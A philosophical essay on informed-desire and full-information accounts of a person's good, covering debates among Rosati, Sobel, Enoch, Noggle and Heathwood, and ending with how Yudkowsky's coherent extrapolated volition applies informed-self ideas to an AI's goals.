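Beaulieu also treats a person's ideals as part of her motives, which suggests a better test. If Ruth already wishes she were kinder, an advisor who has become kinder has changed in a way Ruth cares about. This test works for people who want to change, but it gives no reason to trust the kinder advisor if Ruth is content to be obtuse.

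Norlin objects that Rosati has not shown that the advisor is impossible and can only insist that trying to imagine such a person leads to vexing problems. This seems right. Her claim that only a certain sort of person can appreciate a given life is plausible for normal people, but the advisor isn't one. Nobody has derived a contradiction from the idea of a mind that fully understands both sympathy and obtuseness and prefers one of them.

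But a theorist who defines Ruth's good by her advisor's wishes also has to say which possible mind is her advisor. Velleman raised this problem for Brandt. It matters here because some minds that understood both lives would prefer sympathy and others would prefer obtuseness. So even if Rosati has not proved that the advisor is incoherent, she may have found a serious gap in the theory.

One solution is to let the advisor model other standpoints without adopting them. A father who finds trains boring can still choose the right train set for his daughter, because he knows which one she will enjoy. Similarly, an advisor could keep Ruth's concerns while knowing exactly how each life would seem to the person living it.

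In a comment on a blog post about ideal advisors, co-written by the LessWrong contributor crazy88, Yudkowsky discussed how an AI might work out what a person values. He did not want the enthusiasm he would feel as a heroin addict to count as a reason to give him heroin. He preferred to model how his current values would judge his future experiences. Those values include some concern for whether any new desires he acquires are satisfied. But the model would not have "direct empathy" with his future selves, meaning it would not treat their urges as its own at full strength.

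On this approach, how a life would feel depends on the person who would live it, and Ruth's present concerns determine how much that feeling matters. This seems to be the best reply to Rosati, because the advisor would not misjudge the sympathetic life through ignorance, and she would not have to take on new concerns or change her character to suit each life.

The drawback of keeping Ruth's standpoint is that her present concerns may be narrow. Her advisor might predict perfectly how glad she would be to comfort a friend and still want her to stay obtuse, because Ruth now cares very little about that kind of gladness. Someone who thinks the sympathetic life would be better for Ruth will say that the advisor has not really appreciated it. A desire theorist can answer that the advisor has made no mistake about either life, and that an account of Ruth's good should start from what she cares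 about. They disagree about whether appreciating a life requires finding it good as well as knowing what it is like.

Yudkowsky conceded that his suggestion only moves the problem, because someone still has to construct a set of values that gives weight to a person's future selves without simply taking their side. He also had no good idea how something could value conscious experiences without having any. A model that captured everything about how a life felt might amount to someone living that life, as might the unlimited imagination that Railton gives his advisor.

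## Why a person should care what her informed self wants

Even if an ideal advisor could exist, with a mind large enough to judge every life open to a person, it would still be unclear why her wishes should matter to that person. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with hard choices, such as the choice between a life that develops a person's intellect and one that develops her empathy. An advisor might want the empathetic life for a person who has no interest in it and doesn't see why a hypothetical version of herself should have a say.

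### Rosati's two-level condition

Internalism about a person's good is the view that nothing is good for her unless she could care about it under suitable conditions. How much the view excludes depends on which conditions count as suitable. If hypnosis counted, it would exclude very little, since a skilled hypnotist might get people to care about nearly anything. But it would exclude too much if only a person's present state counted, because a man in a rage may care about nothing except revenge.

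Rosati's solution, which she called two-tier internalism, has two requirements. Something can be good for a person only if:

1. she would care about it for her actual self if she were idealized in some way, for example by being fully informed; and
2. in "ordinary optimal conditions", she would care what that idealized self wanted for her.

Norlin describes a person in ordinary optimal conditions as free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. People can often get close to this on a quiet evening with the relevant facts in front of them. The idealized self can be very unlike any human being, but a person in these ordinary conditions has to think that the idealized self's opinion matters.

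Lonnie, Railton's dehydrated traveller, easily meets both requirements. He wants to feel better and knows he is no expert on dehydration, so when calm he would care what he would want if he understood his condition. Hypnosis fails the second requirement, because hardly anyone cares what she would want if she had been hypnotized.

One could ask why the calm self should have this authority, and then ask the same about whatever gave it to her. Rosati's defenders can reply that people already decide what to care about by thinking calmly about the facts they have. Someone who doubted that method would probably have to use it to examine her doubts. It is reasonable to stop asking at this point, though calm reflection can't correct every effect of a person's upbringing.

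### Advice from someone with more empathy

Ruth, the obtuse young woman who tells her friends about their faults, is a difficult case for the second requirement. Her advisor has acquired empathy to understand the friends and wants Ruth to be kinder. Ruth might not care what this advisor wants. Norlin compares someone in her position to a person who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to.

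The comparison is unfair to Railton's version of the account. Lonnie-Plus considered how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids. An advisor who loved chocolate would likewise know that the actual diner hated it, and would recommend something else. Ruth's advisor also knows that Ruth, as she is now, would get little satisfaction from being kind.

The advisor may still have a reason that Ruth would accept. Suppose the advisor foresees that Ruth's friends will stop calling and that Ruth will be lonely. Ruth doesn't need empathy to care about that. The advisor used empathy to predict how the friends would react, but the advice serves a concern Ruth already has.

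The case is harder if Ruth would not be lonely. Her advisor then wants her to become kinder because the advisor has felt what the friends feel and thinks a sympathetic life is better. If Ruth calmly considers this and still doesn't care what she would want if she had so much more empathy, Rosati's condition implies that her advisor's wish can't make the sympathetic life good for her.

Norlin says it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisors wanted, but he doesn't pursue it. The answer might depend on how we ask. If we asked Ruth whether she cares what she would want with full knowledge of her options, she would probably say yes. If we asked whether she cares what she would want if other people's troubles upset her more, she might say no, even though both questions could describe the same advisor.

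It seems fairer to tell Ruth how her advisor would have to change, since people normally want to know where advice comes from. But a full description can still be slanted. "More easily upset by other people" and "better able to understand her friends" may both be accurate, just as Velleman's professor could accurately picture the same drive in two ways. To apply Rosati's condition, we would have to decide which description Ruth should consider.

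### Ideals she already has

Beaulieu thinks Rosati has too narrow a view of what the actual self brings to this decision. On Rosati's reading, a full-information account identifies a person with her current motivational system, and so can't properly address questions about what kind of person to be. A person's ideals may conflict with her current motives. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are part of her motivational system.

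Suppose Ruth has always admired her grandmother, who noticed when people were unhappy and knew what to say to them. The desire theorist can count this admiration among Ruth's desires without adding anything to the theory, and the admiration gives Ruth some reason of her own to listen to a more empathetic advisor.

But ideals can be as uninformed as other desires. Ruth may not know how exhausting her grandmother found other people's problems. She may also be proud of her honesty and think her grandmother was too ready to tell comforting lies. A fully informed advisor could give up one of these ideals or change their order of importance, and Ruth would again have to decide whether to trust the result.

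### Goods a person does not yet want

As the pineapple case suggested, a thing can suit a person even if she doesn't want it now. Sobel points out that parents rely on this when they tell a child to try something because she might like it. Visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good, and Sobel thinks it would be weird to avoid asking for fear that the answers would give them alien desires.

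Rosati can accept all of this. When people are calm, they usually care about what they would like if they tried it, so pineapple meets both parts of her condition. Ruth's case is different because she would have to acquire a new concern, whereas a person can try pineapple with the tastes she already has. Sobel's examples show that something can be good for a person who doesn't want it now, but they don't show that Ruth has to care what a much kinder self would want.

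Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, goes further by distinguishing goods a person already has from goods she could have. One of her examples is Samia, a newspaper writer who writes only to earn a living. Samia gets no pleasure or happiness from writing and sees no value in it. It is hard to believe that writing is good in itself for her now.

Hawkins therefore proposes a condition on goods that are already part of someone's life. If the person is aware of such a good, she must respond positively to it at the time or have a lasting positive attitude to it, such as valuing a friendship even when she isn't thinking about it. If she is unaware of it, it must be true that she would have responded positively had she been aware. But Hawkins does not require a person to feel any motivation to pursue a good she doesn't have yet. The best choice for someone may be one she does not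 recognise as good, especially if it would require her to change.

Hawkins's view gives a better answer than Rosati's condition in some cases. Suppose a woman's family has taught her that her own wishes don't matter. She is calm and has plenty of information, but she has no interest in going to university and doesn't care what she would want if she knew more. If she went, she would love it within a month. Rosati's condition seems to imply that university can't be good for her, while Hawkins can say that it would be.

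But Hawkins's condition doesn't give the woman a motive to go. It also doesn't establish which of Ruth's two possible lives is better for her, since a kinder Ruth might value her kindness and an obtuse Ruth might enjoy being left alone. Hawkins claims only that the condition is necessary, not that everything that meets it is good. A full-information theorist who adopted it would still have to explain why the advisor's preference between the two lives should count.

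### Whether internalism is true

Both conditions assume some form of internalism. Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, argues that we should not believe it. He examines five arguments Rosati gives for internalism and concludes that none succeeds. He agrees that two-tier internalism would be the best formulation, but argues that it is false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it.

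Suppose a man calmly believes that pleasure is worthless and doesn't care what any better-informed version of himself would think. Hedonism, the theory that pleasure is what is good for people, implies that a warm bath would do him some good if he enjoyed it, but two-tier internalism implies that the pleasure would not be good for him. A full-information account also conflicts with two-tier internalism if his informed self would want him to have the pleasure.

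Rosati's defenders could respond by changing the theories. For example, a full-information account could count an advisor's wishes only for people who would respect them when calm. But the man respects no advisor who knows more than he does, so his good would be limited to what he already cares about when calm, even if he cares about it only because he is badly mistaken about what it is like.

Even if Rosati's five arguments fail, that would not show that internalism is false, since many philosophers accept it because it seems obviously true. Hawkins discusses Dale Dorsey's objection that this is not a good enough reason, because many other intuitions point the opposite way. She replies that people who find internalism compelling rarely find the supposed counterexamples compelling too. This may well be true, but it doesn't help a reader who finds both sides plausible.

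If Sarch is right, Ruth's indifference is no longer an objection to her advisor, because something can be good for her even if it cannot move her. But full-information accounts then lose one of the main reasons to prefer them to an objective theory, which was that they connected a person's good with what she could care about. Without that reason, it is harder to say what is wrong with the simpler claim that friendship is good for Ruth whatever her advisor wants.

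### An advisor who thinks her better off dead

In Sobel's "better off dead" objection, an advisor who has become used to a nearly perfect existence might conclude that her actual self would be better off dead. She might see an ordinary life as we might see our own lives after an accident that caused severe brain damage. Most people would be very reluctant to follow such advice.

Death may sometimes be good for someone, such as a person in severe pain with no hope of recovery. Sobel worries that the advisor would also recommend death to an ordinary, fairly happy person because her life is so much worse than the advisor's, even though such a life can still be well worth living.

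Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose being dead has a value of 0, a woman's ordinary life has a value of 40, and the advisor's life has a value of 100. Psychologists have found that people tend to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains of the same size. If the advisor imagines falling from 100 to 40, she may count the loss of 60 double and give the ordinary life a value of −120. If she imagines death as feeling nothing, she leaves it at 0, and death looks better than the ordinary life.

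The advisor has made two mistakes. She counts the ordinary life as a loss from 100, but the woman has never lived at 100 and doesn't feel that she has lost anything. The advisor also doubles that loss without doubling the loss of 100 that death would be from the advisor's own position. If she doubled both, death would have a value of −200 and the ordinary life would still be better. An advisor who knew exactly how the woman's life felt to her could avoid both mistakes.

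However, an advisor could reach the same conclusion without misjudging how the life feels. She might know exactly how much the woman enjoys her garden and her Friday dinners, but have come to care so much about finer things that this enjoyment no longer seems worth having. More information about the garden would not change her mind, because her standards have changed.

One reply is that such an advisor would want to raise the woman to her own level, because she thinks life at that level is better than either an ordinary life or death. This is plausible if somebody could do it. But we can describe an advisor with a perfect memory and enormous powers of thought without knowing how to turn an ordinary woman into her. If the woman can only live an ordinary life or die, the advisor still has to choose between the two.

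Even if the woman could be raised, she might not want to become someone who found her old life worthless. Rosati's condition at least gives her a way to resist. If she is calm, enjoys her life and doesn't care what such an advisor thinks of it, the advisor's wish can't make death good for her. But the condition that protects her from an inhuman standard also protects people from standards that might improve their lives. Ruth can use it to dismiss an advisor who wants her to be kind.

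### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch's 2005 paper *Why Idealize?* raises a more basic challenge, which Sobel sets out in detail. Enoch asks why a desire theorist should care about informed desires when the theory began with what people actually want.

This is the point of his watch analogy. Charging a watch's battery makes sense only because the time does not depend on the watch. Likewise, improving a person's desires with information makes sense if they are supposed to detect what is good for her. But according to a desire theory, her desires make things good for her, so there seems to be no independent fact for them to detect.

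Enoch concludes that desire theorists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on actual desires, but then the theory gives absurd results in cases like the glass of bleach. Idealizing the desires gives better results, but the only good reason for doing so seems to assume that the theory is false.

A desire theorist could say that getting better results is enough to justify appealing to full information. Enoch thinks this is ad hoc, because in principle many theories could give the same results. Sobel doubts that better results were ever what attracted people to full information. Critics often complain that nobody could know much about what a fully informed person would want, and someone trying to rig a theory to reach particular answers would hardly choose a test whose results were so hard to predict.

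David Lewis had suggested a different reason, that people already reason this way. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and then they trust their desires more. Enoch replies that they do this because they assume, at least implicitly, that some things are good for them independently of their desires and that imagination helps them find out which. On his interpretation, people treat their informed desires as evidence of what is good for them.

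A theorist could admit that people make this assumption but argue that it is mistaken, and then offer a desire theory as a replacement that keeps the useful parts of ordinary practice. Enoch concedes that his argument does not defeat such revisionary theories. This is a substantial concession because Sobel counts Brandt, Railton and Lewis among those who offered their theories as revisions.

### Wanting a thing as it is

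Sobel also gives a reason for idealizing that he says Enoch overlooked. He imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. In an ordinary sense she wants to marry him, but her desire depends on a false idea of what the marriage would be like. Sobel says that such a desire is not really for its object as it is. A desire that would survive an accurate understanding of the marriage responds to the marriage itself.

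So in the watch analogy, the time should instead correspond to what being married to this man would be like. That is an independent fact the woman can get right or wrong, but it does not include whether the marriage would be good for her. Information corrects her expectations of the marriage, and her response to the corrected expectations determines what is good for her.

Sobel's careful ice cream test works similarly. The testers can take all their precautions without knowing which flavour the taster will prefer, and can even run the test double-blind so that nobody can steer the result. They have good reasons for these precautions that do not depend on a prior view about which flavour ought to win.

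Enoch could still say that a person's actual desires should be the starting point because only they keep her good from being alien to her. Sobel replies that this would give authority to every actual desire, including those she rejects, such as a smoker's unwanted craving. People are typically less alienated from the desires they would have if better informed. This is a good reply for most cases, though Ruth may be an exception.

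Donald Hubin also keeps actual desires without giving all of them authority, by counting only what people actually want for its own sake. On this view, the woman may always have wanted companionship and a happy home, and been wrong only in thinking that marrying her sweetheart would provide them. Sobel accepts that this restriction makes an appeal to actual desires much more plausible. Enoch rejects the restricted view because the theorist would still have to explain why some actual desires count and others don't.

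Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, asking again why theorists who base normative facts on our responses count only some of them. Sobel seems to have answered at least part of this question, because he has given a reason to prefer accurate desires that doesn't assume an independent standard of what is good. But a desire can be accurate without having authority over someone else's life. Ruth's advisor might understand the sympathetic life perfectly and want it because of concerns that Ruth doesn't share. The accuracy of the advisor's desire doesn't explain why Ruth's good should depend on those concerns.

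### The forecast that nobody could have

Sobel's reason for idealizing also conflicts with his earlier criticism of full-information accounts. He argues that idealization is meant to give a person what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of each option, and he accepts that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't provide one. But in 1994 he argued that no single advisor could have such a forecast of every life open to a person.

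He acknowledges the problem in a footnote to the 2009 paper, where he recalls his example of first kisses. He still thinks informed-desire theories are the most plausible available, but says he can't answer every serious objection to them in one article. His two positions are consistent, since a theorist can explain what an ideal is for and also believe that nobody could reach it. But if a person's good is defined by the desires of someone with a perfect forecast, it matters a great deal whether such a person could exist.

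Applying the rationale to each option separately could reduce the conflict. One informed self could know exactly what life in the isolated village would be like, and another exactly what journalism would be like, so each would respond to her own life as it is. But the theorist would then have to compare the strength of different selves' desires, as Bykvist does.

An advisor with a very good but imperfect forecast would not remove the conflict either. Her preference between two similar lives could depend on a mistake, and Sobel's rationale gives no reason to defer to her when it does.

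Sobel mentions another rationale, in the spirit of David Hume, that might avoid some of these difficulties. Desires can't be true or false, but reason can discover facts. Someone who forms her desires in light of all the facts has therefore let reason influence them as much as possible. If the facts are true propositions, she might be able to know them all without living every life. Sobel sets this rationale aside because it doesn't seem to be what most defenders of idealization had in mind. Lewis, for example, wanted an advisor who could imagine the options accurately, but he didn't require her to know every truth. The Humean rationale would also give authority to a woman who knew every fact about a marriage and still had no idea what living in it would be like.

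## Accounts that ask for less than full information

A desire theorist who accepts these objections can still hold that a person's good depends on what she wants, but require her to have much less information, or none. Any such account has to deal with the woman who mistakes bleach for water, the person who has never tried pineapple, and people whose upbringing has taught them to want very little.

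Elsie, for example, has spent her whole life on her father's farm. He brought her up to believe that a daughter stays at home and keeps house. At thirty she wants a warm kitchen, enough to eat and no quarrels, and she has all three. She has never met a woman who earns her own money or chooses her own friends. If she lived like that for a year, she would love it and hate to go back. Such a life seems better for her, even though she already has everything she wants.

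### What she could learn or imagine

Norlin suggests, in a single sentence, that "full information" could mean everything a person is capable of knowing. He thinks Rosati might accept this account, because her arguments concern an advisor who knows all there is to know about the options. What a person is capable of knowing would include what is in the glass of the woman with the bleach, since she can find out, and how pineapple tastes, since anyone can try it.

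The account requires only what this person's mind can hold, so it doesn't require too much of a human mind. But someone who could learn either of two things can't always learn both. Elsie could find out what it is like to spend her thirties as a nurse in a city or as a cook on a ship, but not both. Sobel's "too many voices" objection therefore applies here too, because there are many possible Elsies who have each learned as much as one life allows, and they may want different things for her.

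The account also makes a person's good depend on her abilities. A man with advanced dementia may be unable to learn that a bottle contains bleach, however often people tell him. If he wants to drink it, nothing he can know will change his mind. The theorist can reply that he wants the bleach only as a means to quenching his thirst. That gives the right answer, but then the restriction to intrinsic desires explains why the bleach is bad for him, and the limit on information adds nothing.

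David Lewis asked for accurate imagination instead of full information. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), a symposium with Michael Smith and Mark Johnston, he proposed that a thing is a value just in case people would tend to value it under ideal conditions. The relevant condition is full imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Smith points out that Lewis was explaining what it is for anything at all to be a value, so applying his view to one person's good takes a further step.

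A person who has to imagine only the options in front of her is much less likely to be overwhelmed. Someone choosing between two desserts has very little to imagine, and if she has eaten mangoes and oranges, she can probably form a fair idea of pineapple. Whole lives are harder to imagine. Elsie might picture a rented room in the city accurately and still find it frightening, because she pictures it from the point of view of someone who has never been alone.

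The theorist also has to decide which options Elsie should imagine. If she imagines only the ones she has thought of, the farm is her only option. If she imagines every life she could actually lead, the list is as long as the one that caused trouble for full-information accounts.

Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, quotes an objection by Johnston to ideal conditions in general. Someone who learns that an ideal observer would evaluate things differently may coherently answer, "So what?" This is a good answer if the observer has godlike powers, but a much weaker one if she learns that she would stop wanting something if she pictured it correctly, since most people would want to know what they had got wrong.

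### Mistakes and missing information

A still weaker requirement is that a person's wants should not depend on relevant false beliefs. Bernard Williams gave the standard example when writing about reasons for action. A man wants to drink what is in his glass because he believes it is gin, but it is petrol. If we correct his belief, he will no longer want to drink it. Correcting his belief doesn't require him to live a second life or acquire a new character, so neither Sobel's objection nor Rosati's applies.

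But a person who has never thought about pineapple has no false belief to correct. Noggle uses two examples to show why it is hard to stop at correcting false beliefs. Cathy would like a cat but wrongly thinks she is allergic to them. Dave is lonely and would be much happier with a cat, but he has never thought of getting one. If we correct only false beliefs, we can say that Cathy would benefit from a cat but not that Dave would. It is hard to see why we should correct her mistake but not his ignorance.

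Elsie is in Dave's position. If her father has told her that women who leave home always come to grief, correcting that belief might make her curious. But if he has never mentioned other ways to live, she may have no false belief to correct.

A theorist could instead count only information that shows a person how to get what she already wants for its own sake. Donald Hubin's work suggests an account like this. His *What's Special About Humeanism*, which Sobel (2000) reviewed, divides the Humean view into the claim that reasons come from desires, broadly understood, and the claim that anyone who has a reason to pursue an end also has a reason to take the means to it. So a thirsty woman has a reason to drink water and none to drink bleach, whatever she believes is in her glass. Similarly, pineapple would be good for her if she already wants pleasant tastes.

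This doesn't help Elsie, who knows how to keep a kitchen warm. People can also go wrong by having wants that conflict. Hubin (1991) gives the example of someone whose desire to watch the late show every night interferes with things that are more important to her. But Elsie's three wants fit together well.

Shemmer arrives at a similar account by asking what Railton's informed self could reasonably want for the actual self. He argues that it would be unreasonable to want someone's desires to change suddenly and inexplicably. So the informed self should want a person to have a desire only if it would be rational for her to adopt it on learning of the advice. The man with the petrol passes this test, because somebody could show him what is in his glass and he does not want to die.

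Shemmer then imagines a man who has eaten only chocolate ice cream and whose informed self has discovered vanilla. Tasting vanilla caused the informed self to like it, but Shemmer thinks this gives the man no reason to want it unless vanilla serves an aim he already has. Even if the informed self claims that vanilla produces a delight the man has enjoyed before, nobody could check that the two delights feel the same. Shemmer concludes that the informed self can recommend only means to the man's existing aims, or to aims he already has good reason to adopt, and only on evidence that others could in principle verify.

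Shemmer considers this the only coherent reading of Railton, but he doubts that it matches what we mean by well-being. In one example, a man in the mood for an action film goes to a good Bond film and has a terrible time, though he would have loved a drama. On this reading, his informed self could not reasonably have wanted him to choose the drama, because no fact about the films would have justified a change of mind. In another example, a bigot would be happier without the prejudices he grew up with. If he heard that his informed self had come to respect gay people, he would conclude that his informed self was bewitched or insane.

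Shemmer seems too strict about the ice cream. In Gilbert's speed-dating experiment, a stranger's reaction helped people predict their own, and a version of the man who had tried both flavours would be about the best guide to his tastes he could have. Shemmer would reply that relying on the man's general desire for pleasure is circular, since a desire theory is supposed to explain what pleasure is. But a man can want to enjoy his dessert without a theory of enjoyment. The bigot is a more serious problem, because he distrusts everybody whose testimony might change his mind. Elsie may be like him if she trusts only her father.

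### Counting only what she actually wants

Some desire theorists do without a hypothetical self. In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) opposes what he describes as a consensus that a person's good depends on the desires she would have, not on her actual ones. According to Heathwood, Murphy answers the problem of wanting things as means by denying that there are any instrumental desires. On this view, the woman wanted a drink, not bleach, and believed that the glass would provide one.

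A theorist can treat Dave in a similar way. He doesn't want a cat, but he does want companionship, and a cat would give him that. Noggle says that Murphy develops this line of thought, and argues that it brings back hypothetical desires in disguise. Whether a person wants something depends on how she thinks of it. Someone who doesn't know that Venus is the morning star can want to see Venus and be annoyed when a friend wakes her early to look at the morning star. So getting a cat is not literally getting something Dave wants. The theorist has to count anything that amounts to what he wants, and has to explain when one thing amounts to another.

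Noggle thinks this leads to absurd results. For example, if a man would like a minor political career and could get one by converting to an extreme racist ideology and rising through the Ku Klux Klan, the theory implies that doing so would benefit him. The theorist could count only changes that improve the man, but that would move the theory back toward an ideal observer.

Murphy has a good reply in Dave's case. Once the cat moves in, Dave has the companionship he wanted. The cat helps cause this, but Dave doesn't have to have wanted the cat too. The political career is harder for Murphy, because the man would literally have what he wanted. But the theory implies only that one of his wants would be satisfied, and he might still be worse off overall.

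Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, develops this distinction between what is good in itself and what is good all things considered. On the theory he defends, the welfare in a life is

W = (total strength of satisfied desires) − (total strength of frustrated desires),

counting only desires for things for their own sake. A desire is satisfied only while the person still has it, so getting something she has stopped wanting adds nothing.

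The bleach case is hardest for the theory if the woman wants the liquid for its own sake. If that desire has a strength of 10, and being poisoned would frustrate other desires with a total strength of 500, drinking the liquid changes her welfare by 10 − 500 = −490, while leaving it changes her welfare by −10. She is much better off leaving it, and we can conclude this without asking what she would want if she were informed.

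The same calculation works for pineapple. A woman who has no desire for it beforehand may want very much to be tasting it once the first piece is in her mouth. She actually has that desire in the life in which she eats pineapple, so that life contains an extra satisfied desire. Eden Lin defends this kind of approach in *Why Subjectivists About Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019). He argues that the theorist can judge what happens in each possible life by the attitudes the person has in that life. The theorist then doesn't need an idealized self to explain how someone can benefit from things she doesn't yet want.

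The theory has no advisor, so Sobel's and Rosati's objections to advisors do not apply to it. But its defenders must compare how strongly a person wants things in different lives, as Bykvist must. They must also accept that a researcher does not benefit if her work leads to a cure after her death, because by then she no longer wants it. Heathwood thinks the theory is probably false, though for a different reason. It seems to imply that a person benefits when her desires about remote things are satisfied, such as a desire that a stranger she once met on a train succeeds.

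The theory can also explain why Elsie might be better off elsewhere. If each of her three desires has a strength of 10, her welfare on the farm is 30. In the city she might have ten desires of the same strength and satisfy eight of them, for a welfare of 80 − 20 = 60.

However, this result depends on how strongly Elsie wants things. Heathwood imagines sitting in a dentist's waiting room, relishing the background music, while his twin listens to Mozart through headphones. If they want their music equally strongly and all else is equal, he thinks they are equally well off. By the same reasoning, if each of Elsie's desires has a strength of 20, she is as well off in her kitchen as she would be in the city.

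Heathwood can say that Elsie's life is still lacking in other ways, as he says of the man who counts blades of grass, whose life he thinks lacks excellence but not welfare. This is believable about music in a waiting room but less so about Elsie, because the natural complaint is that her upbringing has been bad for her, not just that her life is unimpressive.

Heathwood also says that someone who will never be able to afford the symphony is probably better off not acquiring a taste for it. Elsie's father could use this as an excuse for keeping books out of the house, since reading about other lives would only make her unhappy on the farm. Under the theory, this is a poor excuse, because he is the one keeping her there, and she might be better off than she is now if he taught her to read and let her go.

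### Correcting all but her central concerns

Noggle accepts that some desires need correcting but wants to protect the ones that make someone the person she is. He describes a person's mind as a web. Her deepest convictions and projects are at the centre, together with basic desires that he thinks most people are born with, such as those for love, self-esteem and achievement. Passing whims and desires for particular things are near the edge, and she can lose these without becoming a different person psychologically.

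On his view, we should correct a person's desires near the edge and leave those at the centre alone. A mistaken desire near the edge often fails to serve the deeper desires behind it. We correct it to bring her good closer to what she most cares about, not to detect some independent fact about what is good for her. The bleach and pineapple cases are easy because such desires are rarely central to anyone's life.

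This largely avoids Rosati's objection, since the corrected person keeps her standpoint. It also makes Sobel's objection less serious. Noggle doesn't have to know what he would want as a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi, because becoming either would replace his central concerns. He adds that nobody could say what he would want after such a big change, any more than after a lobotomy.

On Noggle's account, whether learning a trade would be good for Elsie depends on her central concerns. If she has an unmet desire for achievement, Noggle can say that learning a trade would be good for her even though she has never thought of it. But her father may have made keeping house for her family the centre of her life. In that case, the more thoroughly he succeeded, the more firmly Noggle's account preserves the result of her upbringing.

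Noggle partly accepts this kind of consequence. He distinguishes what makes a life go well for the person living it from what kind of person it is best to be, much as choosing a chess move differs from choosing whether to play chess. The choice of what kind of person to be may depend on moral ideals as well as on well-being. He discusses Rosati's example of Randy, who has organised his life around Ayn Rand's philosophy of selfishness but also longs for friends. Randy has to decide which of these two central concerns to give up, and he can use his other values to decide. Elsie might have no such conflict, because nothing in her life has given her a second, competing concern.

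There is also no sharp line between the centre and the edge. Noggle concludes that questions about a person's well-being gradually turn into questions about who she should be. This is plausible, but it means his account is least definite about the most important changes in a life.

### Why Elsie's case calls for more information

The table compares the accounts. The "one-mind" objection is Sobel's and the "standpoint" objection is Rosati's.

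| What the account asks for | Bleach | Pineapple | Elsie | Avoids the one-mind objection? | Avoids the standpoint objection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All she is capable of knowing | Handles it, if she can find out | Handles it | Depends on which life she learns about | Yes, but several informed selves may disagree | Partly |
| Accurate imagination of the options at hand | Handles it | Handles it, if she can imagine the taste | Depends on which options count | Yes, if the options are few | Partly |
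| No relevant false beliefs | Handles it | Fails | Usually fails | Yes | Yes |
| Information about means to her present ends | Handles it | Handles it, if she wants pleasant tastes | Fails | Yes | Yes |
| Advice she could reasonably accept | Handles it | Fails, on Shemmer's view | Probably fails | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing beyond her present desires | Handles it | Handles it, if she wants pleasant tastes | Fails | Yes | Yes |
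| Nothing beyond the desires she has in each life | Handles it | Handles it | Depends on how strong the desires are | Yes | Yes |
| Correction of all but her central concerns | Handles it | Handles it | Depends on her central concerns | Mostly | Mostly |

The accounts that most easily avoid both objections usually have the most trouble with Elsie's case. In the bleach case, the woman's desire to stay alive shows what is wrong with drinking from the glass. Elsie's present desires don't show what is wrong with the farm, because her upbringing restricted them. An account that starts from those desires and corrects only a few mistakes will leave most of that restriction in place.

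Telling her more may not be enough, since hearing that some women have jobs may not make her want one. Noggle describes how this problem leads a theorist step by step towards an ideal observer. Someone might believe his friends when they say that opera would enrich his life, but have no desire to go until he had heard some. Even then, he might need training to appreciate it. He might also be too shy to enjoy being a comedian, or too impatient to appreciate being a parent, and would need a different character to see what he was missing.

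Elsie might have to live in the city, learn to read well and become more confident before she wanted to stay there. Each step makes her a better judge of city life but less like the woman in the kitchen. And if the theorist consults an Elsie who has lived in the city, it is hard to justify ignoring the Elsies who have lived on a ship or in a convent. A theorist who consults them all is close to the full-information account she was trying to avoid.

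In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, Lemaire (2020) argues that it is a mistake to erase or replace adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have adjusted to fit oppressive circumstances. Many philosophers take these preferences as a reason to idealize, but Lemaire argues that a theory without idealization can explain why these people's well-being should not be limited to getting what they have learned to want.

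This is partly right. If only an informed Elsie's wishes counted, and the informed Elsie cared nothing for warm kitchens, then the actual Elsie's kitchen would do her no good. That is hard to believe when she is so glad of it. A theorist who counts the desires Elsie has in each life can say that the kitchen is good for her and that she could have had something better.

But the theorist can say that the city would be better for Elsie than the farm only if she would have more satisfaction there. If Elsie wants her few things strongly enough, the theorist must either accept that the farm is as good for her as the city or give extra weight to an Elsie who has lived in both. That Elsie would prefer the city, but she would also have concerns that the actual Elsie has never had.

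## What "knew more" means in coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the idea of an informed self from one person to everybody. Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal for an AI powerful enough to shape humanity's future. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more", thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had matured together. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed strongly enough.

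Arbital's later wiki article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* has a more specific knowledge clause: "We knew everything the AI knew". This is less than full information, because even a very powerful AI need not know everything. But it could be far more than any person could keep in her head.

Informed selves interest programmers for a practical reason. Telling a chess program to make good moves is useless, because the program can't compute what "good" means. The programmer has to specify something it can compute, such as a move that leads to a win whatever the opponent does. The instruction "Do what is good for this person" has the same problem. Yudkowsky says informed selves appeal to him because adding true beliefs to a model of how someone decides sounds like something a computer could do, at least approximately.

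### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. There are several ways to explain why giving him box A would not help him. He will be disappointed when he opens it and wish he had chosen box B. He wanted the box with the diamond, and he would have asked for box B if he had known where it was.

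All of these explanations are true of Fred, but they don't all hold for Elsie, who has everything she wants on her father's farm. If she stays, she will not be disappointed or wish she had left, and she doesn't now want anything that only the city could give her. She might have chosen the city if she had known more about it, but perhaps only if that included knowing what it is like to live there.

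In a harder version of the example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and we want to know what sort of AI he would want built. He would need years of education, not just a few facts, and would have to consider moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky doubts that today's Fred would recognise the man he would become. But even today's Fred would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, although he doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

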